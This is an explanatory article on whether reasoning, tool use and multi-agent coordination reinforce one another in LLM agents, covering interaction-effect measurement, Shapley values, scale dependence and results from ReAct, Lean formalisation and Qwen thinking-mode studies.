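# How reasoning, tool use and multi-agent interaction reinforce or hinder one another in LLM agents

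## What do reasoning, tool use and interaction between agents each contribute?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is complete. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and handle customer requests. An agent can reason, which here means writing text for itself before it acts or answers, including plans, checks and corrections. It can use tools by calling something outside the model, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a proof checker, and reading the result. It can also work with other agents by exchanging messages with them or contributing to a joint answer.

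Reasoning, tool use and interaction between agents come from different research traditions, and today's agents usually combine at least two of them. It is still unclear whether these abilities add more together than the sum of what they add separately. A model that reasons better might get more out of a search engine, or it might need the search engine less. A team of agents might use tools well, or it might spend its effort on exchanging messages. To judge the evidence, we need to know something about what each ability adds by itself.

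### From predicting text to running in a loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word in a fixed vocabulary. In one call to the model, known as inference, the model reads the prompt and produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can use in one call.

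Everything in an answer therefore comes from the context or from the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. The parameters cannot contain information that appeared after the cut-off date, when the developers fixed the training text (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*).

An LLM first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model with only this training and some practice at following instructions tends to answer immediately, and such models used to do badly even on school arithmetic. Researchers found in 2022 that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy a good deal. The reasoning text that the model then writes is called a chain of thought. Developers now also train models to reason, often by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores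 the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these outcome rewards with process rewards, which grade the reasoning itself. Outcome rewards are easy to apply where answers are easy to check, but they don't show which step or search made the difference.

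The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Its training method scores a group of attempts against one another, so it needs no second model to judge them. During training, the model began to go back over earlier steps and try different approaches, though no one had programmed it to.

To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program, often called a harness. The model's output is either a final response or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one turn of this loop as

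$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, which begins with the task description. The decision function $\pi$, in practice the language model, maps that history to an action $a_t$. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, such as a page of search results, and $\oplus$ appends the action and observation to the history. A tool can influence the model only through this added text, and a message from another agent arrives in much the same way.

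The history keeps growing, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. So even an agent working alone sometimes relies on a condensed history.

### One task in four set-ups

Suppose somebody wants to know which of four companies reported the largest percentage rise in revenue last year. The companies and their figures are invented:

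| Company | Revenue the year before ($m) | Revenue last year ($m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 | 460 | 15% |
| Birch | 90, later corrected to 104 | 117 | 30%, or 12.5% after the correction |
| Cedar | 1,200 | 1,290 | 7.5% |
| Dogwood | 250 | 305 | 22% |

Birch made its correction in a footnote to the new annual report. The right answer is Dogwood, though a hasty reader would pick Birch.

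In the simplest set-up, the model answers immediately, in one call and a few tokens, using only the question and its parameters. If the reports came out after training, its parameters don't contain the figures, and the model may well name whichever company its training text most often linked with growth, in an answer that looks as confident as a correct one.

If the model reasons before answering, it does more computation but gains no new facts about the companies. Every token it writes becomes input for the next, so it can divide 60 by 400, keep the 15% in its context and move on to Birch. Plaat and colleagues suggest that reasoning works because the model is more likely to get each smaller step right, but they warn that errors can accumulate over a long chain. For the revenue question, the gain depends on what the model's parameters hold. If the figures were in the training text, working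 through them may well turn a wrong answer into a right one. Otherwise, the model can at best say that it lacks the data, and at worst it will make up revenues and calculate correctly from them.

The third set-up gives the reasoning model a search tool, so new information comes in for the first time. The model writes that it needs the annual reports and sends a query for Alder's. The results are added to its context, it opens the report, and it now has the figures 400 and 460 to work with. It does the same for the next company. Besides doing the arithmetic, the model now has to reason about what to search for, how to interpret the results and when to stop. This matters most for Birch's report. The search engine can return the page with the footnote, but the model still has to connect the 104 in the footnote with the 90 in last year's press release and redo the division. It needs search to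 see the footnote at all, and without reasoning it may copy the first percentage it finds. People use the word "synergy" for cases like this, where two components together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. An invented example can show how synergy might arise, but not how often it does.

Searching also has a drawback, since four annual reports take up a lot of context. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems*, response quality can fall as the context grows, especially when it fills with material that later steps do not need. The search can also be too narrow. Kim and colleagues describe one run on a financial task in which a single agent searched the web for merger news, looked through company filings, and then spent its next five turns following leads one after another without searching broadly enough.

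The fourth set-up divides the work. An orchestrator, itself an LLM agent, assigns Alder and Birch to one subagent and Cedar and Dogwood to another. Each subagent starts with a fresh context that holds only its assignment, runs its own loop of reasoning and searching, and sends back a few lines. The orchestrator compares the four percentages and answers. If all three agents are copies of the same model with the same search engine, the team has no source of information that a single agent lacks, and a single agent could have found every figure given enough steps and enough room in its context. The team adds more total computation, some of it in parallel, and separate subagent contexts that each hold half the documents.

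In a customer-service example from Anthropic's guide, a subagent reads an order history of more than 2,000 tokens and passes on only the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs, so the rest doesn't clutter the main agent's context. But multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. They also often take longer overall, even though their agents work in parallel, and Anthropic says the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness rather than speed.

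Anthropic's engineers write, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, that "the essence of search is compression". Compression can also discard information that matters. Suppose the first subagent reports "Birch, 90 to 117, up 30%" and leaves out the footnote. The orchestrator will name Birch, with no sign of a mistake in its context. Kim and colleagues call this kind of loss, together with the extra messages, a coordination tax. It arises because knowledge that one agent would hold in a single history has to pass between several agents in shortened form. But a subagent with only two companies to look up may be more likely to notice the footnote. Which effect is larger will depend on the task and the model.

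In a comparison of the third and fourth set-ups, the team may do better simply because it used more tokens, and the single agent might have caught up if it had been allowed as many. A fair test of teamwork needs a matched budget, meaning that both systems may use the same amount of computation.

### Who exchanges messages with whom

An orchestrator with subagents is one way to organise a team. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, which differ in which agents can message each other. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of model calls, where $k$ is the maximum number of steps per agent and $n$ is the number of agents, excluding any orchestrator.

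| Arrangement | Messages | How the answer forms | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | One loop runs to the end | $k$ |
| Independent | From each agent to a final aggregator | The aggregator puts the outputs together | $nk + 1$ |
| Centralised | Between the orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator divides, reviews and combines the work over $r$ rounds | $rnk + r$ |
| Decentralised | Between all agents | The agents discuss for $d$ rounds and seek consensus | $dnk + 1$ |
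| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some between subagents | The orchestrator combines the work, with $p$ rounds of direct exchange | $rnk + r + p$ |

With ten steps per agent, three agents per team and two rounds, a single agent makes about 10 calls, an independent team 31, a decentralised team 61 and a centralised team 62. To match budgets, experimenters must therefore give each team member fewer steps, as Kim and colleagues did.

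Researchers mean different things by the independent arrangement. In this study, the aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. This was a deliberate choice to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Many other systems do vote. The best-known voting method, self-consistency, samples several chains of thought from one model and keeps the most common answer. Plaat and colleagues put its usual benefit at 10 to 20 percentage points over a single chain of thought. A poor result for independent agents without a vote is therefore not evidence against voting.

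In debate, agents answer, read one another's answers and revise. Plaat and colleagues describe its common form, where several copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning over a few rounds, and a version in which two agents take opposing sides and a third judges. The decentralised system of Kim and colleagues also runs as debate rounds, but its agents have tools. This difference matters when comparing results, because most earlier evaluations of multi-agent systems used tasks with no outside environment to search or act in. Debaters without tools could catch a slip in the division for Alder, but they could not find Birch's footnote.

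The line between one agent and several is less clear than it looks in the table. Kim and colleagues count a model that criticises its own draft as a single agent, because everything happens in one sequence of decisions. But Reflexion, a method that Plaat and colleagues class as self-reflection, uses separate prompts to act, evaluate and draw lessons from failures, and a separate copy of the model may handle each one. Anthropic's criterion is easier to apply. It defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. By that standard, a critic is a second agent only if it has its own context; otherwise, its criticism is part of the first agent's reasoning.

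### The claim of mutual benefit

Plaat and colleagues at Leiden University sort the literature on LLM agents into reasoning, acting and interacting, and conclude that work in each category benefits from results in the others. For example, they say that retrieval enables tool use, reflection improves collaboration between agents, and reasoning benefits all three categories. They present these links as a virtuous cycle and claim that the agents' behaviour completes it by supplying new training data.

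*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) similarly models a single agent in which reasoning guides the choice of tools, and the results of tool calls tie the agent's actions to the outside world. This fairly describes how the third set-up answers the revenue question. It shows that one component's output feeds into the next, but that would be true even if better reasoning made no difference to the value of a search.

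A survey's grouping of papers does not test the thesis either. Plaat and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "Agentic LLM" and followed citations, and most of the papers they selected date from 2024. This is a sensible way to map a field, but by their own account most of the approaches concentrate on one of the three aspects. Comparing a paper on search with a paper on reflection, each with its own model and tasks, does not measure the effect of combining the two.

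Their wording could also mean only that researchers in one area borrow techniques from another. If reflection adds five points to a single agent's score and the same five points to a team's, it has improved multi-agent collaboration, as claimed, but the effects of reflection and collaboration merely add up. Plaat and colleagues also blur the categories by placing retrieval and the use of a Python interpreter under reasoning. Anyone who counts a search engine as a tool will read "retrieval enables tool use" as one kind of tool use helping another.

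The survey also covers GTBench, a set of games that runs from tic-tac-toe to negotiation, in which chain of thought and more elaborate reasoning methods did not always help. In another study it includes, on discussions among agents, instructions that encouraged debate raised the risk of errors. Neither result refutes a claim about the field as a whole, but both make it hard to assume that adding an ability is harmless. Testing that assumption requires switching each ability on and off in one model, on one set of tasks, and comparing the scores.

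## How can synergy between abilities be measured?

With two components, such as a planning prompt (A) and a search tool (B), there are four versions of the agent to compare. Let $f(\text{none})$ be the score with neither component, $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ the scores with one of them, and $f(AB)$ the score with both. The interaction effect is

$$I(A,B) = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{none}).$$

The formula is easier to read if we regroup it as $[f(AB) - f(B)] - [f(A) - f(\text{none})]$. This is the gain from A when B is present, minus the gain from A when B is absent. A positive difference is synergy, and a negative one is interference.

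For a real case, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested every combination of three tools. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, had to translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The tools were feedback from the Lean compiler, a search for the definitions of Lean symbols, and draft translations by a smaller specialist model. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and a judging model gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The percentages of faithful translations were:

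| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feedback nor search | 19.75 | 24.50 |
| Search | 33.00 | 36.00 |
| Feedback | 61.25 | 58.75 |
| Feedback and search | 62.00 | 60.50 |

Without drafts, the interaction between feedback and search is 62.00 − 61.25 − 33.00 + 19.75 = −12.5 points. With drafts it is −9.75, and the paper reports the average, −11.1. Each tool helps on its own, but search adds only 0.75 points to an agent that already has feedback, compared with 13.25 to one with no tools. Zhang and colleagues think the two tools overlap, because both draw on the same installation of Lean and a compiler error can reveal much of what a search would find. Their logs fit this explanation. With search available, the agent called the compiler nearly 30% less often, so search saved some trial and error even though it barely raised the score.

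### More than two components

Three components form three pairs, and there may also be an effect that appears only when all three are present. Game theorists measure it with the Harsanyi dividend. As Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) explain in *Beyond Shapley Values*, the dividend of a group is what remains of its score after subtracting the baseline and the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. For a pair, this is the interaction effect above. For three components it is

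$$D(ABC) = f(ABC) - f(AB) - f(AC) - f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) - f(\text{none}),$$

and for a group $S$ of any size

$$D(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

The sum runs over every subgroup $T$, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$. The three-way dividend is also the change in a pair's interaction when the third component is added. In the Lean experiment, adding drafts changed the interaction between feedback and search from −12.5 to −9.75, so the dividend is +2.75.

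*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines a three-way interaction differently. It subtracts only the baseline and the three single effects from the score of the full combination, so the result still includes the pairwise interactions. For the Lean scores, that formula gives −18.75. A reader who saw only this number might conclude that there is a negative interaction among all three tools, when the negative interactions are between pairs.

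Eight scores are already a lot to take in, and five components produce 32. Many researchers therefore boil the results down to one Shapley value per component. Imagine adding the components one at a time and noting how much the score changes as each arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

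Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. Three tools can be added in six orders. Search adds 13.25 points in each of the two orders where it comes first, 11.5 when only drafts precede it, 0.75 when only feedback does, and 1.75 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is 7.0 points. The same method gives 32.5 for feedback and 1.2 for drafts, and apart from rounding, the three values add up to the full gain of 40.75 points.

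Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit, but they can't establish synergy, because each one combines a component's own effect with an equal share of every dividend it takes part in. The Shapley value for search is 7.0 points, but search adds 11 to 13 points to an agent without feedback and only 1 or 2 to an agent with it. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate Shapley values for the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of agents, and write that the method captures both independent contributions and synergy. It does include both, but the total doesn't show how much comes from each. They also replace a module's model with a weaker one instead of removing the module, so a high value for planning shows that a better planner helps, not that planning itself does. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) is more informative because it gives a Harsanyi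 dividend alongside the Shapley values for 32 combinations of agent components.

### Synergy without a better agent

A positive interaction is not always good news. People often run together three claims: that each component helps on its own, that the interaction is positive, and that the combination beats its best part. Three agents with invented success rates show how these can come apart:

| Agent | Neither | Planning | Search | Both | Interaction (points) | Both minus the better part (points) |
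|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 30% | 50% | 45% | +5 | −5 |
| Y | 40% | 50% | 60% | 65% | −5 | +5 |
| Z | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | +5 | +15 |

Agent X has synergy but would still do better without planning. Planning lowers its score by ten points when it has no search tool and by five when it has one, and the positive interaction is only this reduction in harm. Agent Y has no synergy, yet its developer should keep both components. If neither component lowers the score on its own, a positive interaction guarantees that the combination scores higher than either component alone, as with agent Z.

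The Lean agent is a marginal case of Y. It scored 0.75 points higher with feedback and search than with feedback alone, a difference of three theorems out of 400. Adding drafts lowered its score to slightly below that of feedback alone.

In information theory, "synergy" has a different meaning, largely unrelated to whether abilities reinforce one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target, and told them only whether the total was too high or too low. Synergy in this study is information about the group's next moves that the agents' current guesses provide jointly but not individually. A group could have high synergy in this sense and still perform worse than one agent working alone, and Riedl states that showing teams outperform a single agent was not an aim of the study.

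### The scale can decide the sign

Suppose an agent solves 2% of tasks with neither component, 10% with either one alone and 30% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is 30 − 10 − 10 + 2 = +12, which looks like clear synergy. Statisticians often analyse success rates as log-odds instead, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a rise from 2% to 10% is much larger on this scale than one from 42% to 50%.

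| | Neither | Either one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Log-odds | −3.89 | −2.20 | −0.85 |

In log-odds, the interaction is −0.85 + 2.20 + 2.20 − 3.89 = −0.34, which is interference. The agent with both components would solve 18% of tasks if the effects added up in percentage points, and about 38% if they added up in log-odds. It actually solves 30%, which lies between the two.

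Epidemiologists have known for decades that the interaction between two factors can depend on the scale used to measure it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Comparing these risks by subtraction gives a positive interaction of 2.99 percentage points, but comparing them by division gives a negative one, because the joint effect is only 0.78 times the product of the separate effects. Two factors that each have some effect must interact on at least one of these scales, so finding an interaction means little unless we know which scale the researchers used and why they chose it.

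VanderWeele and Knol recommend plain differences for deciding where to use a limited resource. In the invented example, search solves 8 more tasks per hundred for an agent that doesn't plan and 20 more for one that does, so a company with few search licences should give them to the agents that plan. Log-odds make more sense when scores lie close to 0% or 100%, where equal steps in percentage points are hard to compare. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds to define the interaction between reasoning and tool use separately for each question. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* advises reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain, which seems sensible for agents too. The interference between feedback and search in the Lean experiment appears on both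 scales. Without drafts, it is about −0.66 in log-odds.

Some interactions remain under every rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, these are the interactions whose lines cross when the scores are plotted. For example, if planning raises the score without search but lowers it with search, no such rescaling can make the effects additive. Some rescaling always can when each component helps both with and without the other, even if by different amounts. Drafts in the Lean experiment may be an example of crossing, since on average they added 3.9 points without feedback and subtracted 2.0 with it, though the 2.0-point loss could easily be noise.

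### Why one-at-a-time ablations fall short

Most papers on agents report ablations that either remove one component at a time from the full system or add one at a time to the bare model. Measuring the interaction between two components requires four terms: $f(AB)$, $f(A)$, $f(B)$ and $f(\text{none})$. Removal leaves out $f(\text{none})$ and addition leaves out $f(AB)$, so neither method alone can determine the interaction. Removing search from the Lean agent with all three tools lowers performance by 1.75 points, and an ablation table with only that number would make search look almost useless.

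*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) avoided this problem with a full factorial experiment on a system that answers questions about long documents. One feature used a document's table of contents to find relevant sections. Another checked the draft answer for missing parts and searched again to fill the gaps. The first feature raised answer quality by 0.30 points on a five-point scale without the check, but by only about 0.06 with it.

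In a full factorial experiment, every added component doubles the number of versions to run. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. Its main design uses only eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that no aid's average effect gets mixed up with a pairwise interaction. The pairwise interactions, however, get mixed up with one another. For example, we can't tell from the eight scores whether an interaction is between document search and the final validity check or between the agent's memory notes and its validation tool.

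### Budgets and ceilings

Even a complete set of scores can mislead if the versions use different amounts of computation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at each independent attempt, and a checker reliably recognises a correct answer. Three agents working in parallel, with one attempt each, solve 27% of problems, and so does one agent allowed three attempts. Three agents allowed three attempts each have nine in total and solve 61%. The interaction is 61 − 27 − 27 + 10 = +17 points, and it is also positive in log-odds. But teamwork and retrying do not reinforce each other here, because one agent allowed nine attempts would also solve 61%.

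The Lean experiment did not give the versions it compared the same budget. The version without tools answered in a single call, while the full agent had up to 24 steps, so some of the 41.5 points that feedback added may come simply from the chance to try again. Testing a version with no tools and 24 steps to revise its work would have shown whether they do.

A comparison at a single matched budget can mislead. If an orchestrator needs half of a small budget to assign the work, the team will lose at that budget but might win at one ten times as large. Results at several budgets are therefore better evidence.

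A ceiling on scores, by contrast, can make components seem to hinder each other when they don't. If each of two components lifts an agent from 60% to 90%, their effects would add up only if the combination scored 120%. Since it can't score above 100%, the measured interaction will be at least 20 points negative, however well the components work together. Easy tasks can also hide the effect of a single component. On 17 easier simulator tasks, Ho and colleagues' agent scored 0.910 out of 1 without aids and 0.921 in its best version, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On ten harder tasks, the agent scored 0.720 without aids, and the five versions with aids scored between 0.768 and 0.789.

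A ceiling can also lie well below 100%. With all three tools, the Lean agent scored 60 to 65% whether it ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although these models had scored 19 to 28% in a single call. Perhaps the remaining theorems were beyond all of these agents, or the judge was too strict about them. In that case, part of the −11.1 points would reflect a lack of room for improvement rather than overlap between the tools.

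### Checking a claim of synergy

Interactions are harder to distinguish from chance than single effects. In an experiment with four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a component's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many runs. Walter and Belo (2023) warn in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that medical trials of this type are often too small to detect interactions.

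Testing many interactions also makes false positives more likely. Four features have eleven possible interactions, and with independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 43%. In Chong's experiment, only the interaction between the table of contents and the answer check was distinguishable from zero. That effect shrank when other models judged the answers, and Chong calls it suggestive rather than established.

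A reader who comes across a claim that two abilities reinforce each other should ask:

- Are all four scores there, and does "off" mean that the component was absent, or only that a weaker version took its place?
- Does the combination beat its best part?
- Does the interaction have the same sign in percentage points and in log-odds?
- Did every version get the same computation, and the same instructions apart from the component itself?
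- Was there enough room below the ceiling for the separate effects to add up?
- Does the margin of error for the interaction itself exclude zero, and how many other interactions did the researchers test?

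## Does reasoning between actions make tool use more effective?

Most agents today reason before they call a tool, a practice that goes back to a prompting method called ReAct. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the language model PaLM-540B a few worked examples that alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. The model then followed the same pattern on new problems, writing a thought about what it needed to find, sending a search, reading the result and writing another thought.

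Yao and colleagues extend the set of actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is all the text that the model could write. A thought from $L$ changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the history, so it can help only by making a good next step more likely, such as a better query, a better reading of the last result or a decision to stop.

### The ReAct experiment

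Yao and colleagues removed parts of the worked examples to see what each contributed. The model only reasoned when the examples had no actions or observations, only acted when they had no thoughts, and answered immediately when they had none of the three. They tested the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The search tool was deliberately weak, returning only the first five sentences of a page, so that the model would have to work out what to look up. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the interaction effect calculated from those percentages.

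| | Neither | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 28.7 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | +1.0 |
| FEVER | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | +2.8 |

Reasoning and search interact positively on both benchmarks, but on HotpotQA the model did better without Wikipedia. Reasoning alone beat ReAct by two points, and answering directly, with neither reasoning nor search, beat it by a smaller margin. Adding reasoning to search recovered only part of what search had lost. FEVER gives better evidence of synergy, because reasoning lowered the score by 0.8 points without search and raised it by 2.0 with search. Since the effect changes sign, rescaling the scores cannot remove the interaction. Still, these are differences of a point or two in a single model.

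Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts to find out what went wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In many of these errors, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

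Since the two methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them. In one version, the model ran ReAct and, if it had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, switched to a majority vote over 21 chains of thought. This scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, against 33.4% for the vote alone. The other version began with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the samples. It scored 64.6% on FEVER, against 60.4% for the vote alone. These were the best prompting results on each benchmark, but the gain came from choosing between memory and search, not from putting thoughts between actions.

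The larger gains came on tasks that an agent can't complete by reasoning alone. ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. Thoughts raised success on ALFWorld from 45% to 71% with the best of six prompts, and on WebShop from 30.1% to 40.0% with a single prompt. An agent that can't act scores zero in either environment, with or without reasoning, so the whole gain is synergy under the interaction formula. That is correct but not very informative. A more telling comparison restricted the thoughts to the state of the game and what remained to be done. The best score on ALFWorld then fell to 53%, which suggests that the planning and common sense in the thoughts produced much of the gain.

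### Must the reasoning come between the actions?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted this. They went back to ALFWorld and changed the thoughts in the worked examples. One variant moved all the thoughts to the start, and another replaced them with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase unrelated to the task.

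| Success on ALFWorld (%) | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 |

The three GPT models did better with the thoughts at the start, and the placebo lowered their scores only a little or even raised them. Claude Opus had the highest ReAct score, but the placebo cut it by almost half. Perhaps the content of a thought matters more once a model can use it, though one model out of four is weak evidence. Success depended most on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and it fell sharply when they came from a different type of task. That finding applies less to current agents, which learn to call tools in training.

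The point about placement has held up better. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by the model Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all reasoning after a chosen turn and checked whether the model still produced the same actions. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported several later ones.

A training method based on this goes through each run turn by turn and removes a piece of reasoning if, without it, the model still assigns about the same probability to the original actions from that turn to the end. The model then trains on the trimmed runs, and a similar check guides its reinforcement learning. Compared with the usual training, the agent wrote 32% fewer reasoning tokens on a set of simulated science tasks, 80% fewer on WebShop, 46% fewer on tasks with everyday apps and 62% fewer on search questions, with comparable success.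 So an agent seems to need new reasoning when something has changed, and can otherwise keep following its plan.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, which makes the four-way comparison easier to run. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking, and with and without web search, Python and a file reader. It uses four benchmarks: GAIA (practical tasks that usually need tools), GPQA (expert-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and MuSiQue (multi-step look-up questions). The interactions below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

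| | Neither | Thinking | Tools | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GAIA | 4.8 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 21.8 | +2.9 |
| 8B, GPQA | 44.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 45.5 | +0.5 |
| 8B, AIME | 18.3 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 40.0 | +1.6 |
| 8B, MuSiQue | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 | +0.5 |
| 32B, GAIA | 9.1 | 11.5 | 20.6 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| 32B, GPQA | 53.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 | 60.1 | +5.5 |
| 32B, AIME | 21.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 45.0 | −6.6 |
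| 32B, MuSiQue | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | +5.5 |

Thinking helped the agent with tools in every row of the table. It helped the model almost as much without tools, so the gains from thinking and from tools are mostly roughly additive. For the smaller model on GAIA, thinking added 2.9 points more with tools than without, but this difference is slightly negative in log-odds (−0.17). The AIME scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, in which case the difference of −6.6 points amounts to four problems.

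On GPQA, tools lowered the scores of both models. Żywot and colleagues attribute this to indiscriminate searches, whose results displaced correct knowledge. Thinking reduced the larger model's drop from 6.5 points to 1.0, but that model still scored highest with thinking and no tools. Token use also differed between the conditions. Thinking nearly doubled the number of tokens the smaller model used with tools, from 10,100 to 19,500 per question.

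Thinking doesn't always help, even in strong models. On *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, thinking improved most models' results, but not those of Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), customer-service agents had to write a private thought before every step. GPT-4.1's score rose on airline requests but fell from 63.48% to 52.46% on retail requests. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking improved perception and planning in simulated environments but lowered success at precise movements such as alignment.

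### Do agents that deliberate make better calls?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how much agents reason before each tool call. They trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning with a code interpreter. Some agents were what they call reactive, thinking briefly and calling the tool often, while deliberative agents reasoned more before each call and made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded. Reactive agents had much lower success rates, and the strongest agents were consistently deliberative.

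Yu and colleagues conclude that careful reasoning enables accurate tool calls, but differences in ability alone could also explain their data. A model that writes better code needs fewer retries, so it will make fewer calls and succeed more often however long it thinks beforehand. The agents differed in starting model and training recipe, and nobody assigned them to a mode. Establishing cause would require varying the amount of reasoning while holding everything else fixed.

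Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) came close to doing that in *The Reasoning Trap*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks twice, with the same data, reward and settings. One version had to reason before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The average reward on validation tasks began at 0.22 and rose to 0.45 with reasoning, but only to 0.28 without. This is good evidence that reasoning caused better tool use in that model, although the reasoning version could also write more tokens. Reasoning also had a serious side effect, which the last part of this section describes.

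### What reasoning changes in a tool call

Reasoning can most obviously improve the query, but the same reasoning can lead to different queries. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, froze a model's reasoning just before a tool call and had it write the call 16 times. On average, the 16 calls fell into about three groups with different purposes. Reasoning can also make queries worse. In one CCTU case, Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking adjusted its parameters after a failed query and found the answer. With thinking, it changed several parameters at once in each attempt and never found the right combination. *ToolSearcher* (2026), which studies how models find the right tool in a large collection, compared three general-purpose models with thinking on and off and found that thinking didn't improve their choices overall.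 It suggests that extra reasoning may widen the search beyond what the task requires.

After a tool call, the agent has to interpret the result. Yao and colleagues saw agents that didn't reason between actions lose track of the game's state, for example by repeatedly trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. In WebShop, reasoning helped the model connect a vague request with a messy product page. Asked for a "space-saving" bench, it reasoned that one available in 39 by 18 by 18 inches would be suitable.

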